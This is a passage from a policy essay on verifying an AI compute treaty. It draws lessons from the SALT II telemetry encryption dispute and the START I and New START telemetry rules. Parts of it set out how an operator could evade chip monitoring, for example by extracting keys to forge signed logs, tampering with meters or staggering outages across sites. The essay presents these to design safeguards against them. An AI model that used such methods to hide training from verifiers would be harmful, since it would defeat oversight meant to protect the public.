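If each outage could hide a tenth of the new-model limit, a 10,000-chip site would have a grace period of seven hours at the slower rate. An outage like Facebook's would just fit within that, but not if the drafters used the faster rate or the limit for existing models. A broken undersea cable would take too long to repair under any of these assumptions. A large site with a serious fault would have to idle its chips or send its reports another way. A backup satellite link might well be cheaper than leaving 10,000 chips idle for a month.

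Replacing failed chips could take unexpectedly long, because Article V of the draft treaty requires 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval before anyone moves AI chips. The emergency exception covers only transfers for safety or security. To avoid this delay, a site would need to keep approved spares in the building, or the treaty would need an exception for repairs.

Some repairs will miss even a generous deadline. A trucking company can ask for more time within five days after its driver reports the fault, and the agency may grant it if the company is making a good-faith effort. Until the agency decides, the company counts as compliant if it follows the other rules. If the same rule applied to chips that were still running, the operator could compute unobserved while a request was pending. It would be much safer to extend the deadline automatically for chips that the verifier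 knows are off, and to refuse extensions for the rest.

### Stored logs and the device that writes them

A chip that cannot send reports may still be able to log its activity and deliver the log later, as two of the Russian radiation stations did with their measurements. To make the log hard to alter, the chip can number each entry in sequence, add a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry, and sign the result. Deleting an entry then leaves a gap in the numbering, and changing one means that its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry.

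This protects the log only if the chip's recorder is reliable. The verifier cannot send new challenges during an outage, so it has to rely on the chip's clock and counter. An operator who had extracted the chip's key could train a forbidden model during the gap, then write a false history with correct numbering and signatures. An operator who had tampered with the meter that counts operations would not need the key, because the chip would sign the wrong figures.

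The electronic loggers that record truck drivers' hours have had this problem. Manufacturers certify their own devices. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the American regulator struck 133 of them off its approved list in November 2026, the most it had ever removed at once. The American Trucking Associations, an industry group, wants a new approval process. Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* describes drivers at one fleet who swore that their logger came with an editing service that routinely gave them extra hours on demand. If so, the fleet's logs could have looked complete.

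The verifier can compare a log with a measurement that the operator does not control. If the log shows idle chips while a separate meter shows full power, one of them is wrong. But the comparison is slow, and the verifier gets the log only after the gap has ended. By then a forbidden model might already exist, with copies elsewhere. Stored logs could shorten a dispute considerably, but they are a poor reason to let a large site keep running while it isn't reporting.

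### Proof that the repair worked

Under the European rules, a boat's own national authorities approve the removal of a tracker for repair and confirm that it works again. The same rule in an AI treaty would let the monitored state certify its own repairs, so the verifier should check them instead.

Sending every chip a new challenge would show whether any had disappeared or changed places during the reporting gap, if the answers were compared with the register of chips that Article V requires each state to update at least every 90 days. The operator should also keep the broken part for inspectors. Otherwise, a technician who replaced a damaged network card could throw away the best evidence that the fault was real.

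A single valid report should not end an outage. Otherwise, an operator could restore the link for a minute, start a new grace period and go silent again. Electronic logging devices in American trucks record a data-transfer fault as a malfunction only if it persists through three further checks in a row. A treaty could apply a similar rule to repairs, requiring several valid reports in a row before a fault counts as repaired.

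### Limits on repeated outages

A state could use a series of short outages to complete a prohibited run, even if it made genuine repairs between them. European rules for boats address a similar problem with a yearly limit. The fourth time a boat stops reporting in a calendar year, the authorities must check its device and look for tampering, although the outage does not prove that the captain is cheating.

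The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar allowance under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Designers could not predict the size of an explosion exactly, so a test meant to stay just below the limit might exceed it. In October 1974 the US ambassador, Walter Stoessel, reached an oral understanding with the Soviets about tests that accidentally exceeded the limit by a small amount.

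In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Iklé (1976), the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called the understanding "too loose" and warned that it could make compliance hard to monitor. He wanted tighter criteria and a formal Soviet commitment to them. He had learned of the understanding only two months earlier.

In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, President Ford's national security adviser, Scowcroft, set out the terms that Stoessel was to confirm in Moscow. "One or two slight unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, but either side could ask for consultations about them. The United States would also review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit. Scowcroft told Stoessel not to commit the United States to any figure for how large a slight breach could be.

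In January 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance (Reagan Library, 1984). The administration repeated the allowance and found that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, but acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous and that it could reach no definitive conclusion. Without a numerical definition of "slight", the two governments had no agreed way to decide whether a particular test fell within the allowance, though a definition would not have removed the uncertainty in measuring explosions from far away.

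An AI treaty should therefore define the size of permitted outages as well as their number. Three outages a year could mean three hours without reports from a small cluster or three weeks without reports from a huge one. A better unit is the chip-day, which is one H100 not reporting for one day. At the slower rate, about 29,000 chip-days are enough to train a prohibited new model, and about 2,900 are enough for prohibited training of an existing one. The treaty could set a yearly allowance well below those totals and require an investigation when a state uses it up.

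All of a state's data centres would have to share a single allowance for time when chips aren't reporting, because an operator can save a half-trained model, copy it to another data centre and continue training there. If ten sites with 10,000 chips each went silent one after another, for seven hours each, they could complete a prohibited training run between them, with no site doing more than a tenth of it.

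Ordinary breakdowns could use up such an allowance quickly. Suppose a 10,000-chip site loses five chips a day, as the failure rates from Meta's training runs suggest it might, and each stays silent for eight days until a technician replaces it. About 40 chips are then silent at any time, or 14,600 chip-days a year. The site would pass 2,900 chip-days in just over ten weeks without any cheating. Raising the allowance to cover these breakdowns would allow a cheating operator the same amount of unreported computing. Instead, the operator could stop the count for each dead chip by promptly disconnecting it and locking it in a store that the verifier had sealed.

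## The SALT II dispute over encrypted missile telemetry

The word "slight" was one of several undefined terms in the arms agreements of the 1970s. SALT II, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, let each side encrypt its missile test data unless this "impedes verification". It did not specify when encryption impeded verification. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the rule, the Soviet Union denied it, and in 1986 Ronald Reagan cited the encryption when he abandoned the treaty's limits.

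### What a missile's signals revealed

A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. The United States listened in on Soviet tests with "national technical means", the treaty's term for the satellites, radars and listening posts that a state owns and uses to check another state's compliance.

Satellite photographs could show how many silos and submarines the Soviet Union had, but they were much less useful for checking the limits that SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), placed on the missiles themselves.

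| Limit on land-based intercontinental missiles | What the other side had to measure |
|---|---|
| One new type each. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent from existing types, or if it had different stages or fuel | Size, stages, fuel, launch-weight and throw-weight |
| No missile heavier than the heaviest in service in 1979 | Launch-weight and throw-weight |
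| No more warheads on an existing type than it had already carried in tests | The number of release manoeuvres |
| On existing single-warhead types with an aiming device, a warhead of at least half the throw-weight | Warhead weight and throw-weight |

Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys. Telemetry helps determine it because a rocket's mass equals its thrust divided by its acceleration. Suppose an engine burns 300 kilograms of fuel a second and expels it at 3,000 metres a second, producing a thrust of 900,000 newtons. If the missile is accelerating at 30 metres per second squared, its mass at that moment is 30,000 kilograms.

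An outside observer could get a fair estimate of a missile's acceleration from radar, but a lighter missile with a weaker engine would accelerate in the same way. Fuel-flow data would distinguish the two. An American official told Robinson (1979), in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, that the launch-weight and throw-weight would be hard to determine if coding hid that data.

Telemetry could also reveal warhead releases. When the upper part of a missile releases a warhead, it becomes lighter, so the same small engine accelerates it faster. The treaty counted every release manoeuvre in a test, even if no warhead came off. Otherwise a side could have practised releasing more warheads than the missile was allowed to carry.

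Robinson reported that each test used about 50 channels of telemetry, and not all of them mattered to the treaty. For example, SALT II did not limit a missile's accuracy, and Soviet negotiators said they should be free to encrypt accuracy data. This was a legitimate secret, but the missiles transmitted it alongside data that the United States needed.

### Coded tests during the negotiations

For several years American negotiators had orders not to mention telemetry, because their government did not want to reveal how much it could intercept. According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), a Soviet negotiator eventually used the word, which opened the subject for discussion.

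The Soviets began encrypting some telemetry channels in the mid-1970s. Robinson reported that they stopped after the United States complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two countries discussed compliance with their arms agreements. On 29 July 1978 they tested an SS-18, their largest missile, and encrypted much of its telemetry. Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact* described a complex code that hid the data from the warheads.

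When the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, went to Moscow for talks in October, the Soviets rejected an American proposal for a written understanding on which test data each side could scramble, according to Beecher's *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating* (1978). Stansfield Turner, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), then pressed for a ban on all encoding. The New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979) reported that some of his colleagues thought he exaggerated how much the data mattered.

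Vance met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, again in Geneva on 21 December. As Vance understood him, Gromyko accepted in principle that neither side should withhold telemetry if doing so impeded verification. The Soviets tested another SS-18 that day and again encrypted its telemetry.

In his *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (22 December 1978), Vance noted a gap in this agreement. Gromyko had not expressly acknowledged that withholding telemetry could impede verification, and the Soviets had earlier called telemetry irrelevant to verification. Gromyko suggested that the Commission could consider any disputes.

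The next day Vance told Gromyko that the practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. In his *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), he reported that Gromyko "did not contradict" him and would recommend the modified language to the Politburo. This was weak evidence of an agreement, because Gromyko had merely not disputed a statement in a private conversation, and the Soviet government could still take a different view later.

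American officials saw the weakness, and in January 1979 they told Moscow that the test of 21 December was an example of what the new provision would ban. The New York Times reported that the Soviets had not replied by the end of the month. The treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed does not mention either test.

Another coded SS-18 test followed in April. Kaiser (1979), in *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*, reported a journalist's claim that 29 of the test's 31 radio channels were in code. Carter's officials replied that the test came before the two sides settled the coding issue, and that it involved an old missile whose data the United States did not need. A sceptical Senate aide asked how anyone could be sure the missile was old if some of the identifying data were encoded.

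The United States also lost its listening stations in Iran that winter because of the revolution there. The stations had monitored Soviet missile tests around the clock, and their loss made the signals that American intelligence could still receive and read more valuable.

### What the treaty allowed and what it left open

Article XV of SALT II prohibits "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". An attached statement, the Second Common Understanding, applies this to telemetry. Each side is "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information during testing, including its encryption", but neither may engage in "deliberate denial" of telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance".

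This clause names encryption only as an example, so it could cover other ways of withholding data. Robinson had described one in April, a "tape bucket" that the Soviets were developing. The missile would record its measurements on tape and drop the tape by parachute, leaving nothing to intercept.

To prove a violation, an accuser had to show that the other side withheld data, that it did so deliberately, and that the missing data were needed to check one of the treaty's limits. The first two were easy to show because missile signals are not encrypted by accident. The dispute was almost entirely about whether the data were needed, which American negotiators had conceded was a "judgment call", according to the Washington Post.

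Article XVII lets the Standing Consultative Commission consider questions of "unintended impeding of verification". A broken transmitter would clearly qualify, and some deliberate encryption might too. A government could encrypt a channel to protect its accuracy data without knowing that the other side was using the same channel to work out the throw-weight.

The treaty therefore distinguished fault from denial, but it gave the parties little help in deciding which had occurred. It did not list the measurements each side needed or set a deadline for an explanation. Neither side had to give the Commission information. The treaty did not require a missile programme to stop while the parties argued, and it created no presumption for or against the side that had withheld data.

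Edward Rowny, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, called the December 1978 compromise a "Catch 22" in the Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. In his view, the Soviets promised not to encrypt data relevant to the treaty, then kept the relevant subjects out of the treaty. That was too harsh, because the signed treaty did limit launch-weight, throw-weight and warheads. His objection applies better to missile accuracy, which the treaty did not cover.

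A list of required data would have made the rule much clearer. *SALT Shakers* (Miller, 1985), an article defending SALT II, called the treaty "maddeningly vague" about encryption. Miller attributed this to both governments wanting to keep the right to encrypt, and to the risk that a more specific rule would disclose what American intelligence could do. But if Beecher's report is right, the United States was willing to discuss some kind of list in October 1978, and the Soviets refused.

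### Which data were missing?

The two governments had set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, and it had resolved earlier suspicions. In the mid-1970s the Soviets appeared to be building extra missile silos. Miller recalls that they settled the matter by giving the Americans information showing that the new structures held no missiles.

The Commission was much less useful after Reagan took office in 1981. Everard finds in *Arms Control Discourse* that the administration heavily downplayed the Commission's role between 1981 and 1985, and that cheating accusations in the press made useful discussion even harder. The Soviet Union also had less reason to cooperate over a treaty that the United States would not ratify.

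*Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts* (Gertz, 1985) describes an exchange from a secret American report. The Americans asked why the Soviets had concealed data from a test of a new missile, the SS-25. The Soviet commissioner denied the charge but added that the two countries had "no strict obligations" under an unratified treaty. He also asked the Americans what information they could not pick up.

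The Americans refused to say which telemetry channels they needed, because the answer would have shown the Soviets the limits of American listening equipment. If the Americans had named channel 12, for example, the Soviets would have learned that the United States could receive it, understood what it measured, and had no good substitute for it. The Soviets could then have hidden other secrets where the Americans were not listening, or sent misleading readings on channel 12. Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence specialist whom Gertz interviewed, complained that the designers of American listening systems had given too little thought to this kind of manipulation.

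Because the Americans kept quiet, however, the Soviets could reply that nobody had told them what was missing. Asking what was missing was not, by itself, evidence of good or bad faith. A government acting in good faith might have asked because the treaty did not specify which channels to leave unencrypted, but a government might also have asked only to learn about American intelligence.

The Reagan administration tried to find a way round this. According to the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), a secret interagency paper prepared for the Commission's October session, the United States had asked the Soviets to stop all encryption. That request revealed nothing, but it asked for more than the treaty required. The Americans had also suggested that the Soviets return to the practices in effect when Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty.

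This second proposal was cleverer because it set a standard without naming any channel, and the Americans could say they had assessed those practices in 1979 and found them acceptable. But the standard was open to dispute, because the Soviets had coded much of the data from an SS-18 only two months before the signing. An agreed record of which channels were open in June 1979 would have helped, but the treaty did not contain one.

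Miller wrote in July 1985 that the Soviets were refusing to discuss such matters in the Commission. The American paper suggests that the Soviets did reply, but with a request they could expect the Americans to reject. In either case, the Commission had no power to break the deadlock. The agencies recommended taking substantially the same approach in October as in the previous session.

### The American findings of 1984 and 1985

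In its January 1984 report to Congress, held in the Reagan Library, the administration formally found that Soviet encryption of missile telemetry had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment afterwards.

The finding is different for the periods before and after 1981 because the treaty was signed but never ratified. A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it has a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Both countries had this duty until 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify. That decision ended the Soviet Union's legal duty as well, leaving only the political commitments that each country had made separately not to undercut the treaty.

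The timing weakens the legal half of the finding. Both Miller and the Washington Post date the sharp rise in Soviet coding to around 1981, when the legal duty was ending or had already ended. A legal violation would therefore have to rest on the smaller amount of coding between June 1979 and the end of 1980. Ralph Earle, who had led the American negotiators at the end of the SALT II talks, told the newspaper that in his "subjective view" the increase in Soviet coding was connected to the earlier US announcement that it would not ratify the treaty.

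That would help explain the Soviet decision, but it would not show that the encryption was harmless. The administration repeated its finding in a public report in February 1985, and the Reagan Library (1985) reproduces the covering letter. According to the secret report that Gertz described, the United States had no other normally available source of data on the two new land-based missiles, the SS-24 and SS-25, or on a new submarine missile. If so, the encryption very probably impeded verification, whatever its purpose.

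The Soviets always maintained that their encryption complied with the treaty. Their position had some merit, because the treaty expressly permitted encryption, and the United States would not identify the missing data and had declined to ratify the treaty. But the Soviets could have left the engine and release data unencrypted without asking anyone, because the treaty's limits on throw-weight and warheads made it fairly obvious that such data would matter.

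The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that campaigned against Soviet arms violations, accused the Soviets in *Violating SALT* of jamming American satellites during missile tests. Jamming would have been much harder to defend than encryption, since it would have breached a separate ban on interfering with the other side's equipment. The administration's public findings did not include the charge.

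### Was the SS-25 a new missile?

Encryption mattered most in the dispute over the SS-25. In 1982 the Soviets began testing the SS-24 and declared it their one permitted new type. Early in 1983 they began testing a second missile, the SS-25, which they described as a modernised version of the SS-13 from the 1960s. The SS-25 was legal if its throw-weight was within 5 per cent of the SS-13's and its other features matched closely enough.

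The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the difference at 50 per cent. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25. Suppose the American estimates were 100 units for the SS-13 and 150 for the SS-25. For the SS-25 to be legal, the true figures would have to be something like 120 and 125, which differ by about 4 per cent. The Americans would have had to make large errors about both missiles, each in the direction that suited the Soviet case, or a very large error about one.

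An error about the SS-13 was plausible because the Soviets had deployed few of them and American intelligence on the missile was weaker than on newer ones, according to the Arms Control Association, a private group that favoured SALT, which Miller cites. It was also hard to rule out an error about the SS-25, since American officials said the Soviets had encrypted the telemetry from its tests more heavily than from any others.

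The second American argument applied even if the Soviet description was correct. SALT II required a single-warhead missile of an existing type to carry a warhead weighing at least half the missile's throw-weight, so that nobody could quickly fit it with several smaller ones. The administration concluded that the SS-25 failed this requirement too, but the January 1984 report based that conclusion on "the one test for which data are available".

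The same report called the evidence that the SS-25 was a new type "somewhat ambiguous" and the violation only "probable". Reagan dropped the qualification a year later in the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), citing "convincing evidence" from two years of tests.

The American charges are in some tension, because the more confident the United States became about the SS-25's throw-weight, the less completely the coding could have blocked verification. They are still compatible, since coding can impede verification without preventing it. An attached statement also described concealment as a measure meant to "hinder" verification, which could include coding that delayed a firm conclusion by two years. But the treaty did not specify how much delay or uncertainty counted as impeding, so each government could apply its own standard.

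The Soviets deployed the SS-25 without waiting for an answer. By the spring of 1985 they had told the Commission that they had deployed 18 launchers, and in June 1986 Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, put the number of missiles at 72. American officials called the violation irreversible because nobody could erase what the Soviets had learned from the tests. Miller pointed out that the encryption was easier to correct, since the Soviets could use less of it in the next test.

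Reagan announced on 27 May 1986 that the United States would no longer observe the SALT limits. On 28 November it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles, exceeding the treaty's combined limit of 1,320 such bombers and multiple-warhead missile launchers. *National Security Decision Directive 260*, which Reagan signed in 1987, gave the "continuing pattern" of Soviet violations as the primary reason for the decision and cited "almost total encryption" of missile telemetry.

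Encryption was one of several reasons SALT II ended. Reagan had other complaints, including a large radar in Siberia that he considered a violation of a separate treaty on missile defence. SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if both countries had ratified it. But the encryption dispute had gone on for almost eight years since the July 1978 test, and neither the treaty nor the Commission had produced an answer that both governments accepted.

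### How far the comparison with chips holds

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties through hardware would mostly be ones that nuclear arms control has already solved. The two sides eventually solved the telemetry problem too, when the START treaties required them to hand over the data. The paper also recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can easily improve. SALT II let the Commission consider improvements, but any change needed the consent of both governments.

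The comparison with chips is weakest on cause. Anyone who intercepted the missile signals could see that the Soviets had chosen to encrypt them, but when chip reports go missing, the verifier may not know whether anyone stopped them deliberately. SALT II therefore offers almost no guidance on how to tell a broken network from a deliberate blackout.

The SALT II dispute is more useful as a guide to defining the duty to report. American intelligence was intercepting signals that the Soviets sent to their own engineers, so it could not describe the data it needed without revealing what it could intercept. A chip's reports would be addressed to the verifier, and their contents need not be secret. The treaty could therefore list the required contents and deadlines in an annex. If a report failed to arrive, the parties would not have to argue about whether this "impedes verification", and the verifier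 could tell a state exactly which data were missing if it asked.

The Soviet question could still cause trouble later. Suppose the chips at a Chinese data centre stop reporting and the United States learns from an intercepted message that they are training a forbidden model. The United States might refuse to produce the message for fear of losing the source, and China could then reply that it had seen no evidence. Sources that both sides know about, such as power meters and inspectors, would make the dispute easier to settle openly.

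The parties to a chip treaty would also have much less time to reach a finding. The United States made its first formal finding on encryption five and a half years after the July 1978 test, and its firm finding on the SS-25 about two years after the missile's first flight. 10,000 unobserved H100s could reach the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about three days. As with the SS-25 tests, resuming normal reporting afterwards would not undo the result.

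Drafters could also handle ratification better. If states started reporting before an AI treaty came into force, any of them could argue, as the Soviet commissioner did, that it had no strict obligations. A separate interim agreement could bind them to report from the first day.

### The old wording in Article X

Scher and colleagues reuse the Cold War language in Article X of their draft. Each party would agree not to interfere with the others' national technical means, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by those means. The commentary traces the non-interference language to the 1972 treaty on missile defence, which also contained the concealment clause that SALT II later repeated. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that some governments may no longer use the term "national technical means", but say they kept it so readers could compare the draft with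 older treaties.

The clause might not apply to chip reports. Article II defines national technical means as a party's own satellite, aerial, cyber, signals and other remote-sensing capabilities. A signed report that a chip sends to the Coalition Technical Body is none of these. A state that stopped its chips' reports would probably breach its chip-monitoring duties under Article VII, but it could argue that it had not concealed anything from another party's satellites.

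The clause may be too broad in other respects. Data centres routinely encrypt their customers' traffic, which hinders foreign intelligence services that rely on cyber or signals collection. SALT II defined concealment as an act intended to hinder verification, and explicitly allowed encryption otherwise. The draft has neither provision, so a party could accuse a rival of concealment for using ordinary commercial security. Negotiators could prevent this by listing the kinds of encryption that are always permitted.

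The draft also has no equivalent of SALT II's reference to "unintended" impeding. Article XI lets a party raise "ambiguous situations", which would include a site that has stopped reporting, and it clearly improves on SALT II by setting deadlines for replies. But Article XI does not require the monitored state to preserve the broken equipment or hand over its logs, which might show whether the cause was a fault.

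Article X could also discourage governments from sharing intelligence. It describes the parties' own intelligence as a key source of information and promises to protect state secrets, but it requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If the United States gave the Technical Body secret evidence about a Chinese data centre that had stopped reporting, the Technical Body would have to pass it to China. American officials would have the same reason to stay silent as their predecessors had when the Soviets asked which telemetry channels the United States needed. An exception for intelligence about the receiving state would remove that problem, although the accused state would then have to answer evidence it could not see.

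## How the START treaties required the data itself

In START I, which George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 31 July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other their telemetry. An accuser now usually had to show only that required data had not arrived, whereas under SALT II it had to show that a denial of data was deliberate and that it impeded verification. START I was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. Its rules for incomplete recordings are perhaps the closest any treaty has come to a rule for failed chip reports.

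### What each side had to hand over

Article X, as reproduced by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, applied to every test flight of a long-range missile launched from land or from a submarine. The testing side had to take measurements on board and broadcast all of them. It could not do anything that "denies full access" to the data, and the article's examples are encryption, jamming, encapsulation, and broadcasting on a narrow radio beam that the other side's receivers might miss. Encapsulation means storing the measurements in something that comes down with the missile or drops from it, like the "tape bucket" that worried American officials in 1979.

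Article IX of START I also dropped the word "deliberate" from SALT II's ban on "deliberate concealment measures", instead banning "concealment measures that impede verification". The word "concealment" still suggests intent, but an accuser no longer had to prove intent separately. For telemetry, the more specific rules in Article X made the question of intent largely irrelevant.

After each test, the testing side had to hand over recordings of the broadcast and the information needed to interpret them. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* lists this information. The list includes the layout of the data, and the names and conversion factors for any readings needed to work out how fast each stage accelerated, when the stages separated and when each warhead came off. The testing side also had to supply an acceleration profile with at least five values a second, accurate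 to better than a tenth of a metre per second squared where possible.

In the SALT II commission, the Americans would not say which channels they needed, and the commission could not solve this problem. Under START, each side received a recording of every channel, and the protocol named the physical quantities that mattered, so neither government had to reveal what its own listening posts could pick up.

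The testing side could still choose what to measure, so it might have left out an awkward reading. The acceleration profile limited such omissions. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, an official American commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a side that had made no relevant measurements would still have to provide a profile based on its engineers' estimates. A chip treaty could likewise require the operator to estimate how much the chips had computed if a meter failed, and the verifier could compare the estimate with power readings.

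A side could use the recordings only if it could play them. In the U.S. State Department's *JCIC Correspondence* (1991), each government agreed to demonstrate its tapes and equipment to up to 17 observers from the other side, answer all their questions about playback and let them keep the tapes. Each side could also acquire the other's playback equipment, with training and spare parts. If a side later wanted to use different tapes or equipment, it had to demonstrate them at least 30 days before the first test that used them. Chips could present the same problem if a software update changed the report format, because a verifier that could not read the new reports would have no valid reports.

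More than three years passed between the signing and the treaty's entry into force. In the meantime, the demonstrations went ahead under provisional rules. Each government also stated separately that it intended to stop encrypting and jamming its tests within 120 days of the signing. Those statements were voluntary, so they would not have resolved the Soviet complaint of the 1980s that nobody had strict obligations under an unratified treaty.

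### Secrecy that each side could use

START I let each side hide some data by encapsulating or encrypting measurements from up to eleven test flights a year. No more than four of those flights could involve any one type of missile that had flown with a device for releasing warheads, and a flight that used both methods counted as two.

The protocol banned encryption of the data that mattered most. A side could use encryption only on flights of former or retired types of missile and on up to two flights a year of a single type in service. On those flights, it could encrypt only data about the missile's front section, and only after that section had separated from the rest. It could never encrypt data about the rocket stages or the warhead-releasing device. Article X also barred a side from sending such data through a warhead's transmitter, whose data format it did not have to explain to the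 other side.

The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol* required each advance notice of a test flight to state whether the flight would use encryption or encapsulation. A missing channel on a flight that had declared neither was therefore suspicious in a way it had not been under SALT II. An AI treaty could treat maintenance similarly, with a yearly quota and advance notice, though the chips would have to be verifiably off.

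Testers encapsulated data mostly because hot gas forms around a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere and blocks its radio signals, so the warhead has to store its readings. The testing side had to hand over these recordings only if it recovered them, since nobody could guarantee finding them after the flight. A side could therefore withhold an embarrassing recording by claiming to have lost it.

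The testing side had to broadcast the readings from before and after the radio blackout where it could, and repeat some of the stored readings afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists commentary explains that these broadcasts would help the other side check whether the tapes were authentic. A verifier could similarly compare a chip's stored log with the last report before an outage and the first one after it. This could expose a careless forgery, but it would not prove that the entries recorded during the outage were true.

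### When a recording was missing or unreadable

The protocol had a rule for failed recordings. The testing side had to list every period for which it had no recording or only a poor one, and to explain each gap "where possible". A side that did not know why its recorder had stopped could say so without breaking the rule, but it still had to list the gap.

Other faults might appear only when the tapes arrived, because copying, handling or shipping had damaged them. The receiving side could then complain, giving the test date, the tape number, the affected periods and the problem it had processing the data. The testing side had to reply with an explanation or, if possible, new copies. The two sides later lengthened all three deadlines.

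| Step | Original deadline | Revised deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The testing side hands over the tapes | 50 days after the flight | 65 days |
| The receiving side complains about them | 45 days after receiving them | 60 days |
| The testing side explains or sends new copies | 30 days after the complaint | 45 days |

Under the revised deadlines, a side might wait 170 days after a flight for an explanation of a bad tape. That delay was tolerable because missiles take years to develop and deploy. In 170 days, 10,000 unobserved H100s could complete 58 prohibited training runs one after another, at the slower rate used above. A chip treaty could copy the steps, but it would have to cut the deadlines to hours or require the chips to stop until the explanation arrived.

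The protocol had no test for whether an explanation was good enough and no limit on how many tapes could be faulty in a year. A side with a poor record could keep testing missiles, and nobody had to presume it was cheating. If the receiving side was still dissatisfied, it could take the matter to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), the body the treaty set up to discuss compliance.

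The complaint procedure also starts only when tapes arrive, so it does not cover a side that sends nothing. That side would miss the handover deadline and breach Article X, and it would have no automatic right to extra time for repairs.

### Telemetry disputes in the commission

The JCIC handled technical detail well. The U.S. Department of Defense lists 55 agreements that the parties reached there, and at least eight concern telemetry, including the two that lengthened the deadlines. The parties could make such changes without amending the treaty, as long as the changes did not alter its substantive rights or obligations.

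A side testing a missile might receive the missile's signals at one station and relay them to a distant one before recording them. This could affect the times on the tape, which could easily have caused suspicion. In August 2003 the United States and Russia agreed to allow such relays if the summary sent with each tape disclosed the relay and explained how the testing side had marked the times, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXV* (2003).

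The commission was less successful at settling accusations. Like its SALT predecessor, it depended on agreement and could not impose a ruling. A 2005 US government report on arms control compliance, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, found that Russia had "in some instances failed to comply" with its duty to provide telemetry. Material was missing from only some of its tests, and the report counted this as a violation of Article X and the protocol.

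The finding is only a few lines long. Reaching it meant comparing the list of required items with what Russia had sent. That did not require estimating a missile's throw-weight, working out which channels American intelligence needed, or proving that anyone in Moscow had meant to hide something.

But the report gives no reason for the missing data. Russia might have lost recordings, disagreed about which items it owed, or withheld something sensitive. Each would call for a different response, but the finding would read the same. With a list of required chip reports, the verifier could likewise prove within minutes that a report was missing but still not know why.

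According to the same report, other parties had also questioned American conduct over telemetry and other matters, and some of their questions had been under discussion since 1995. Each government judged its own conduct as well as the other's. The United States reviewed the questions and decided that it was in full compliance. It admitted to occasional errors in carrying out its arms control agreements, but said it had corrected the errors.

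A later American compliance report found that Russia had kept to the treaty's main limits on weapons for all 15 years, but that a number of long-standing issues remained unresolved when the treaty ended (quoted in Arms Control Association, 2010). Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators on the next treaty, told reporters that the two sides had dropped those disputes (The Moscow Times, 2010).

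The United States could drop them because it had other evidence when a tape was missing. START I also provided for 12 types of inspection and exhibition, regular exchanges of data and permanent monitors at some sites. The parties to a chip treaty could likewise tolerate a few missing reports if inspectors and power meters covered the same machines, but they would have to be much stricter if the reports were their main evidence.

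### New START's smaller exchange

Russia wanted to stop sharing telemetry when START I ended, and the disagreement delayed the next treaty, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported during the negotiations. New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, kept a much smaller exchange. The two countries would share telemetry from an equal number of launches, up to five a year each, and each chose which of its own launches to share.

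This was a large concession, because a government could share data from an old missile that the other side already understood and withhold data from tests of a new one. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, thought it acceptable. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes him as saying, "We don't need telemetry to monitor compliance with this treaty." Flight data had helped to check START I's limits because that treaty restricted throw-weight and assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile. New START didn't limit throw-weight, and its inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles.

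Five launches was only a maximum. The Daily Signal, then a publication of the Heritage Foundation, complained that the two sides had agreed to exchange data on just one launch from 2011, and warned that this would hide Russia's work on new missiles. Its concern was reasonable, although checking the treaty's limits no longer required those missiles' flight data.

The change also made missing data much harder to interpret. Under START I, a missing tape from any test was a breach unless an exception applied. Under New START, most launches produced no shared data even when both sides complied, so a missing recording could indicate a breach only if a government had agreed to share data from that launch. A chip treaty that let each state choose which data centres reported would have a worse version of this problem, because a state could train a forbidden model at a site that never had to report.

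### Russia's suspension and the end of the treaty

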